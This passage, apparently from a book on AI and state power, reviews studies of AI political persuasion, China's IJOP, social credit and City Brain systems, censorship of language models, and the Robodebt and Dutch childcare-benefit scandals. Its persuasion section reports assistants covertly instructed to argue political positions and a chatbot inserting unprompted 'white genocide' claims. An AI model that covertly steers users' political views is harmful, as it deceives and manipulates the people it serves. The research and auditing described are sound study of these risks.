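Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Facts helped change the minds of people who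 disagreed, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote than by using it to argue with opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

The basic result also holds for newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four leading models on 6,157 people, and even the least persuasive, Grok 4, had a clear effect.

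### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built one resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Its instructions were to mention the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Another group used a neutral assistant for the eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

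| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden version rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everybody's home screen. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances saw over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded, so the small number of mentions doesn't fully explain the result. A sentence or two about basic income in a conversation about a household budget is probably too weak to change anyone's mind.

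Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the neutral version and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### From conversations to votes

To estimate how many votes a laboratory effect would win, a campaign has to know how many people would agree to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

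The first column below shows their own estimate, which uses an experiment on college fees for undocumented immigrants. The second column applies the same response rate to the choice of a president, using the midpoint of Lin and colleagues' range.

| | Policy question | Presidential candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who see the advertisement | 130 million | 130 million |
| Conversations, at 0.9 per cent | 1.15 million | 1.15 million |
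| Effect immediately afterwards | 13 points | 2.5 points |
| Effect about a month later | 5 points | 0.8 points |
| Votes gained | about 57,000 | about 10,000 |
| Net gain if a rival's equally good chatbot reaches 80 per cent as many people | about 11,000 | about 2,000 |

In the candidate column, a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale is counted as winning over 0.8 per cent of the people who talked to the AI. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how many of them were close to undecided. Both columns rely on the assumptions that everyone votes and that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. The last row relies on the assumption that rival campaigns cancel out, which these experiments did not test.

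Ten thousand votes spread across the United States would rarely matter. Concentrating on one close state doesn't help much either, because so few people respond. In a state with 5 million adults, the same campaign would gain about 370 votes before the other side replies.

Chen and colleagues calculate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for video advertisements. This comparison strongly favours the chatbot, because they assume that the chatbot works as well in real life as in the survey, but that an advertisement has only 1 per cent of its survey effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14 per cent, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote.

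### Is mass steering feasible?

A conversation with an AI costs about five cents in computing, and the AI argues better by text than world-champion debaters. Even a cheap model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o when Hackenburg's team used a second model to choose its replies. A campaign could also test its arguments on simulated voters first. People are already bringing political questions to chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from the AI company Anthropic, found that state primaries in May 2026 raised the share of political conversations by about 20 per cent.

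That share was still only about half a per cent, and just 3 per cent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Surveys by the research organisation Epoch AI suggest that only about 4 per cent of American adults used Claude in a given week that spring. But the share was also low on Velez and colleagues' platform, where 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections. At that rate, somebody who has ten conversations a week would discuss the election about once every 14 weeks.

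Competition limits AI persuasion less reliably than attention does. If two campaigns have equally good chatbots, their efforts may largely cancel out, as in the table. But two versions of the same OpenAI model differed by 3.5 points, so a party with private access to better post-training could have a real advantage. The small model's success suggests rivals could catch up, though perhaps not before the election.

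People seem to distrust a chatbot more for being partisan than for being an AI. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that conversations with ChatGPT were less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A campaign's own chatbot is obviously partisan, so it may be less persuasive outside the laboratory than one that appears neutral.

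AI conversation currently has limited power to change votes in ordinary campaigns, mostly because it is hard to get voters' attention. The danger seems greater in contests that voters know little about, such as ballot measures and local elections. Voters have weaker opinions in these contests, fewer rivals compete to persuade them, and a few hundred votes can decide the result.

### When one company controls the assistant

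A company that runs the assistant most people use doesn't need advertisements to start a conversation with them. No rival takes part in that conversation, and users have no particular reason to think the company partisan.

The Velez experiment gives a rough idea of how many people's opinions AI conversation could change. Free Systems reports that about half of American adults, some 130 million people, use chatbots. If one company served them all and moved 1 per cent of them on a question like basic income, it would change the opinions of 1.3 million people. Changing their choice of president would be harder. In the laboratory, the effect on views of candidates was about an eighth of the effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation, and an eighth of 1 per cent would be about 160,000 people. If they all voted and had all switched from the rival, the gap between the candidates would change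 by about 320,000 votes. Kennedy's margin of 0.2 per cent would be about 300,000 votes at recent turnout, so this could decide a very close election.

The estimate is weak because the 1-point effect is uncertain. The experiment's results are compatible with no effect on that question or with an effect of nearly 4 points. Velez and colleagues also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the assistant more chances to influence them than it would normally have.

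On the other hand, a determined company could do more than the researchers, who only added an instruction to an existing model. It could train a model to be persuasive, choose the model's sources, or wait for users to raise a subject themselves. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers asked people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect on basic income, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

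Such a company would have trouble measuring its success because ballots are secret. Hackenburg's team could train a model to choose persuasive replies because it had ratings of people's opinions before and after 56,283 conversations. A company would have to run surveys or infer opinions from what users write, and any of the employees needed to build and maintain that system could expose the company.

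Outsiders could also detect hidden persuasion, because it has to appear in the assistant's answers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Detecting a subtler bias would take systematic testing, with auditors asking the assistant the same questions every week and comparing the answers. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to measure political bias, but a company's internal tests offer little protection if its own leaders decide to introduce the bias. Outside auditors could miss an instruction that applies only to certain users, such as undecided voters in one state, unless some of those users shared their conversations.

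Even a successful audit helps only if people can act on it. Users who learn that an assistant is biased can switch to another one, and a court or regulator can order the company to stop. Neither remedy works if the government decides which assistants people may use and what the assistants may say, as it can in countries like China, where the state controls information.

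## China's data systems for policing and social credit

The Chinese state can do more than decide what people read. It runs the police, the courts and the licensing offices, so it can act directly on what its data suggests about a person or a company. Foreign accounts often treat its data systems as one machine, but three of the best known do quite different jobs:

| System | Who runs it | What it mainly tracks | What can follow |
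|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), Xinjiang | Police | Everyone in the region | Questioning, travel limits, detention |
| Social credit system | Courts, regulators, local governments | Companies, and people who disobey court judgments | Loss of subsidies, travel bans |
| City Brains | City and district governments | Traffic, waste, crowds, emergency calls | Fines, clean-up crews, police call-outs |

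### The Xinjiang platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in the far west of China. From late 2016 the government carried out mass detentions there, in what it described as a fight against terrorism. By credible estimates, it held up to a million people in "political education" camps.

Much of what outsiders know about the IJOP comes from a phone app that police and other officials used to send it data and receive its instructions. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what a Berlin security firm found when it reverse-engineered the app. The researchers had no password, so they saw the forms and menus but not the central system's records or calculations.

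The platform drew on cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards. Some checkpoints secretly collected identifying numbers from passing phones. Officials gathered much of the other data manually. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes regularly, and the app had fields for details such as blood type and height.

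The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, people who had stopped using a smartphone, and people who seldom used their front door. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

Much of the platform seems to have run on rules of the form "if a, then b", although the authorities advertised it as sophisticated. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, the system sent an officer to find out why. The officer picked a reason from a menu, such as "borrowed" or "rental", and recorded whether the case needed further investigation. When the system recognised a wanted person at a checkpoint, it could direct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

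Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) examines a leaked list of over 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials detained after the platform flagged them. One woman was on the list because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about a tenth of the cases, but did not accuse any of these people of violence. About four in five of them were on the list because they were related to a suspect.

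A leaked bulletin from June 2017 shows that some of the flags were weak evidence of terrorism. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that the platform had found 1,869,100 Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Zapya. The bulletin claims that 32 of them, or about one in 58,000, had joined terrorist organisations. The Aksu list still treats using Zapya as grounds for suspicion. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

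### What the officers did with the flags

The platform flagged people, but officials decided whom to detain. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these decisions.

Another bulletin from the same leak gives the results of six days' work in southern Xinjiang, where the platform had flagged 24,412 people:

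| What officials did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Listed them as "temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

Even if officials cleared all 419 people in the last row, they cleared fewer than 2% of those flagged. The flags were so weak that a serious investigation would surely have cleared far more.

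An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local areas had arrest quotas, so officials picked up drunks, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy, and accused them of extremism. In routine checks, officials were often lenient. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. They had far too many checks to do properly, and the official was not sure whether the reason for the leniency "is our conscience or that we are tired".

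This seems to conflict with *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for an Australian think tank, which says that police had orders to follow the platform unquestioningly even though early versions misidentified people. Both accounts could be true, since an officer who could not openly disagree with a flag could still make a false entry. False entries were risky, because the app scored officials on their work and the campaign also detained officials seen as disloyal.

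The officers therefore had some power to protect people, but they lacked the time to investigate and the authority to say that a flag was wrong. A false all-clear might save one villager, but it left the rule in place and hid the mistake from anyone who might have corrected it.

The people flagged had even less chance to correct a mistake. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall after police had released him from a detention centre. When he protested that he had been released because he was innocent, police told him to keep away from public places, because "They update the list every day." By 2018 and 2019 officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, so a wrong entry could also count against someone applying for work or aid.

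### Social credit: blacklists and company files

*China's Social Credit System in 2025*, a guide by the consultancy ChoZan, describes social credit as a system that connects data that agencies already hold, such as court records and regulators' lists, so that they can enforce penalties consistently. There is no national score that decides what each citizen may do, though many people outside China believe there is.

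The best-known national part of social credit for individuals is a blacklist kept by the Supreme People's Court. It names people who have not obeyed a court judgment, often by failing to pay a debt, and they can lose the right to buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Some local pilots have gone further. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started residents on 1,000 points and adjusted the total for things such as volunteering and traffic offences. Stories about a national citizen score often describe schemes like this one as if they covered the whole country.

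Companies do get overall compliance scores, which each region calculates by combining a company's penalties, blacklist entries, and tax and environmental ratings (Zumholz 2025, *Comprehensive Score*). A national standard for these scores took effect in June 2025.

In March 2025, China's central leadership issued a guideline with 23 measures for improving social credit. A Chinese government notice says the system should cover "all types of entities" under unified rules, which suggests the rules were not unified before. *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* (Interesse) lists the penalties for companies that officials class as seriously dishonest, including bans on receiving government funds and tax incentives and on issuing securities. Industry blacklists are also expanding, for example in property and energy.

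Under rules in force since April 2026, a company on these lists can apply to have a negative record removed. According to CMS's *Corporate reputation in China*, if the application succeeds, the credit databases must stop using or sharing the record. A company therefore has a reason to change its behaviour and a way to make its file reflect the change, whereas Alim had neither. But the procedure offers weaker protection in a political case, because the Communist Party controls the courts that would have to overrule an official.

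### City Brains

Alibaba launched the first City Brain in Hangzhou in 2016, originally to manage traffic. Other cities have built similar systems for a wider range of tasks. Ryan and colleagues describe the one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, which tracks 150 "vital signs" such as emergency calls, visitors to parks and illegal dumping. Western media reported in 2021 that it had at least 290,000 cameras.

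Smaller platforms in Pudong's towns feed into the City Brain. In 2023 one of these towns, Zhangjiang, ordered software from the technology company Baidu to detect street vendors and badly parked cars and bicycles. The software also had to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, though the tender did not specify what kind of crowd. The same cameras can therefore help a city clear its pavements and the police break up a protest. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared over 8,000 video channels with the police.

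It is much harder to find out how well these systems work. Ryan and colleagues rely largely on state media, tenders and announcements, and they warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate. A tender shows what a town wanted to buy, but not whether the software worked.

A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes, but it didn't report how many innocent people the system had stopped. If a city's cameras check 10 million faces a day and wrongly match one in 100,000, the police get 100 false alarms a day. Similarly, faster journeys are little evidence that the system improves traffic unless somebody independent compares them with journeys on similar roads that it doesn't control.

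### Language models as censors and clerks

Chinese law requires internet companies to censor their own platforms. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of this work, and that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms. But after reading more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they concluded that companies still need people to recognise satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive.

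The language models are also censored. A 2025 national standard requires developers to test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. Ryan and colleagues asked Alibaba's model, Qwen, about a photograph of a rally against China's treatment of the Uyghurs. In English, it gave a fairly balanced description and mentioned international concern about surveillance. In Chinese, it described a rally "with politically biased content" and repeated official positions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that similar censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to other models trained on its answers.

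Minority languages are a weak point. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) discusses a law that took effect in mid-2026 and directs local governments to improve their early warnings of ethnic "risks and hazards". The models tested for the essay still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. The state is funding better models in these languages because companies have little commercial reason to build them, but that work has not yet reached the models people ordinarily use.

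Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. One in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. Hangzhou added DeepSeek to its City Brain in February 2025. Ryan and colleagues thought such uses were still at an early stage.

The clearest change in how officials make decisions is in Shanghai, where prosecutors use an AI system that can review evidence and recommend sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and complete an approval form for a superior. Prosecutors with doubtful cases can avoid this paperwork by agreeing with the system, which makes automation bias more likely. Defence lawyers can't correct for this because they can't see the data or the model behind the recommendation.

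### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence on whether these purchases help the government. It compares local protests with local government purchases. The data cover 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

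After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and places that bought more had less unrest later. This alone does not show that the technology reduced unrest, because a nervous government might buy cameras and hire more police at the same time. The economists therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

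This is good evidence that facial recognition helps suppress protest, though it doesn't show exactly how. IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* offers the natural explanation that people stay at home when the police can easily identify them. The police might also have arrested the organisers of earlier protests. The incident database is built from news reports, so if censorship tightened in the same places, recorded unrest could fall by more than actual unrest.

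Deterrence also has limits. In late 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police later traced protesters, even some who had covered their faces, and visited them at home to warn them not to protest again. By helping police find protesters, the technology probably made further protests less likely.

### Is it one working loop?

*The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (Global Issues, 2026), an interview about China's use of AI, claims that AI "links surveillance data directly to narrative control and police action". Some links do exist. The Xinjiang platform's use of phone records led to arrests, and Baidu says it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases. It is less clear that the parts form a single system, or that the system learns from its results.

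ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined about 76,000 procurement notices and found that co-ordination between surveillance projects was "partial at best". When the Xinjiang platform lost track of somebody, its app let the officer choose "left Xinjiang" from a menu, which suggests that the platform did not receive data from other provinces. Human Rights Watch checked nearly 200 identity numbers from the Aksu list against the Supreme Court's social credit blacklist and found only two matches, so being sent to a camp evidently did not put people on it automatically.

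Police purchases have become more alike since then. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) found that police bureaus in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong were buying similar equipment, including AI that identifies people by their faces or other physical features. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the study used more than 300,000 procurement records. But two police forces can buy the same cameras without sharing a database, much as Soviet ministries bought computers that could not exchange data. Language models may make it easier to combine records kept in different formats, but only if police bureaus share them.

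Better connections would not remove the errors at the source. Officials in Xinjiang reported checks they had not really made, for much the same reasons Soviet managers sent planners false figures. People also learned how to get past the machines. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student from a Muslim minority, set off an alarm at a mall checkpoint in 2019. She had forgotten her usual method of pretending she had left her identity card at home and acting like a wealthy student from the Han majority.

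Officials also had no good way to find out when the platform had flagged someone wrongly. Once they had sent 15,683 people to camps, nobody could observe what those people would have done at home. If no attack followed, officials could credit the platform even if none of the detainees had been dangerous. The housing office with the eviction model had a similar problem, but it could at least hold a lottery and compare the results.

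Outsiders can supply less and less of the missing information. ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) reports that access to archives and fieldwork in China has dwindled, and that data security laws now treat routine research as possible espionage. Most of the detailed evidence about the Xinjiang platform dates from 2016 to 2020, and the platform may work differently today.

A City Brain could work quite well for rubbish and traffic, because people will usually report a broken street light even when they fear the government, and a city can count its emergency calls. People are much less likely to say that a policy is unjust. Former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to their families, to neighbours or online. A government that listens to those conversations learns little about what people think. The 2022 protests showed discontent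 that the government's monitoring had either missed or failed to make the leadership act on, and the leadership dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

### Does control need accuracy?

Someone could argue that a system full of errors can still serve the government's purpose, because the government mainly wants people to obey, and that requires fear more than accurate data. Vague rules may even help. One man from Xinjiang said that people did not know which apps or websites were unlawful, so a cautious person would avoid far more than the law banned.

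The argument is strong, but deterrence also needs some accuracy. If the police detain 30 per cent of people who criticise the government and 1 per cent of those who keep quiet, criticism raises a person's risk by 29 percentage points. That would silence most people, even though the police miss 70 per cent of critics. If quotas lead the police to detain 30 per cent of the quiet people too, keeping quiet no longer reduces anyone's risk. Detention in Xinjiang moved some way in this direction. A million detainees would be about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims, and many of them had broken no law.

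In practice, people probably stay afraid despite this logic, because they can't see the true rates and will do whatever might lower their risk. Mass detention also physically controls the people detained, whether or not it deters others. So the opposing view seems right about preventing protest, which a government can do with crude rules, false reports and unconnected databases, as long as it has enough police and no court can stop them.

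Surveillance works less well for a government that wants to change what people believe. China's Ethnic Unity Law aims to "forge a strong sense of the community of the Chinese people". Cameras and language models can record whether a family speaks Mandarin in public and posts approved messages, but a family that feels this sense of community would produce the same records as one that is only frightened. The data would show success in either case.

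## Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal: when human review fails

The police in Xinjiang could act on weak evidence because no court, newspaper or opposition party was able to stop them. Australia and the Netherlands have all three, yet benefit offices in both countries wrongly pursued huge numbers of people for years. The technology was fairly simple. The Australian scheme, which people came to call Robodebt, relied on basic division.

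### Dividing a year by 26

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers tell the tax office only what they paid someone over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two figures. When they disagreed, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a program spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

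Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

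| | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$550 | A$100 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her false debt to A$6,435. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to do that.

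For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but it had used a mismatch only as a reason to look at someone's file. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

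Under Robodebt, the person had to prove the figure wrong, and anyone who didn't reply got a debt. Some debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would average most people's incomes. Some people who did reply confirmed online that their yearly income was correct, which it was, without knowing that the program would then average it.

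### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Suppose it had 100 officers, each with 1,600 hours a year for reviewing cases:

| Caseload | Cases per officer per year | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 a year | 200 | 8 hours |
| 20,000 a week | 10,400 | about 9 minutes |

An officer can read a letter in nine minutes, but can't get payslips from a café that closed four years ago. Giving every case eight hours would have taken 5,200 officers. The department didn't plan for even nine minutes per case, because its promised savings depended on keeping staff out of the process almost entirely. The online system worked so badly that the department later had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

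By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme eventually raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Newspapers reported that families had received demands at Christmas and that a young man had died by suicide.

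### Five years of warnings

The government had advice that averaging might be unlawful before the scheme began. The warnings kept coming:

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, say averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet doesn't mention averaging and says no new law is needed |
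| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, tells the minister that averaging produces wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack people who complain |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says the law doesn't permit averaging | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors find no legal basis for a debt that a claimant, Masterton, is challenging in court | The department recalculates her debt as zero |
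| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income can't prove a debt without further evidence | The government ends the practice in November |

Several bodies outside the department looked at the scheme during these years, and none stopped it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Officials supplied a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no law or court case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's report in April did not address whether the scheme was legal, but concluded that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report in response to critics. The Royal Commission found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy",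 according to The Canberra Times.

Claimants could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won because the tribunal member decided that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department reworked their cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department similarly recalculated Masterton's debt, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. A second claimant, Amato, obtained a court declaration in November 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt.

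The Royal Commission found in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict that opens the government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she was startled by the dishonesty and collusion that hid Robodebt's lack of a legal basis, and by how little the official watchdogs did to hinder the scheme.

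The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer either for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not hear their key admissions. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister.

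The government refunded about A$746 million to 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The latest cost is a settlement that a court approved in June 2026. It adds A$475 million in compensation to an earlier A$112 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share the new compensation, which comes to A$3,800 each on average. Those who want their losses assessed individually will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

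### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so it often has to ask for money back. In 2013 it began using a risk model to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies mostly on official investigations, describes how it worked. Developers built the model from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant.

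One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Low income also raised the score, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). A model like this can reinforce its own bias. Suppose one in ten applications from each group contains a mistake, and staff check 500 of 1,000 applications from foreigners but only 100 of 1,000 from Dutch citizens. They will find 50 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. If the next version of the model treats unchecked applications as correct, it will learn that foreigners make five times as many mistakes.

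When the model selected a family, the authority suspended its payments before anybody had found anything wrong. The civil servant who reviewed the file saw a high score but no reason for it. Parents who asked what was missing from their application often got no answer. Even thousands of facts predicted individual outcomes badly in the Fragile Families Challenge, so there was little reason to trust the score.

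The reviewers could label parents as fraudsters over small mistakes. Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year. For a low-income family, the benefit could cover 96 per cent, or €11,520, which left the parents to pay €480. If they paid part of the €480 late, the authority could demand the whole €11,520 back. A high-income family, which got only a third of its costs back, would owe €4,000 for the same mistake. If staff had labelled the parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically found deliberate intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. The authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

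Staff also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The authority had to show that its fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, so it had a financial reason to demand money whether or not the accusations were right.

Families lost jobs and homes, and some parents divorced. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the state had promised at least €30,000 to everyone it had wrongly accused of fraud. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election that March and led the next government too.

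Amnesty International blames the model for only part of this. Random selection would have been fairer, but the selected families would still have faced the all-or-nothing repayment rule. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019, so parents could lose their appeals even when a judge could see that their mistake was trivial.

### The SyRI ruling

A Dutch court stopped another fraud-detection system much sooner. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let government agencies combine their records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and flag people for investigation. The agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the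 court couldn't check how it worked or whether it discriminated.

The groups didn't have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused, which would have been very hard because people generally weren't told it had flagged them. In effect, the secrecy counted against the government. In Robodebt, by contrast, each claimant had to find out how the department had calculated a debt before challenging it.

OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* notes that people hailed the ruling as pioneering because it was the first in the world to stop a digital welfare system for violating human rights. But it applied to only one law, and the tax authority kept using its childcare model for another five months.

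### What the reviewers lacked

The four conditions for meaningful oversight fail in both cases, though in different ways:

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The department had no fortnightly income figures unless the claimant found them | Reviewers saw a score but not the reasons for it |
| Time | The plan was for most cases to go through with no review | Staff used a €3,000 threshold instead of looking at each request for a payment plan |
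| Competence | Compliance officers struggled with the online system | Some staff took a person's nationality as a sign of fraud |
| Authority | Officers had to send people back to the website, and the tribunal could cancel a debt but didn't end averaging | Reviewers could call someone a fraudster, but the rules made even a small mistake very expensive |

These conditions explain what went wrong in individual cases, but much less about the people in charge. Senior Australian officials had the 2014 legal advice, several years to consider it, and the authority to stop the scheme. Some of them hid the advice instead. They had promised ministers savings, and admitting the problem would have meant giving those savings up. People can have everything that oversight requires and still not want to use it, so at least one overseer must have nothing to lose if the system stops.

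This also makes Robodebt an imperfect example of the fear that nobody is in control. No one seemed able to help the claimants, but some people higher up knew quite well what the process was doing.

### How well do people check machines?

Most Robodebt cases had no human reviewer, and Dutch reviewers who were given an unexplained score had little basis for challenging it. Automation bias, the usual explanation for failures of human review, therefore explains less of these two cases than one might expect.

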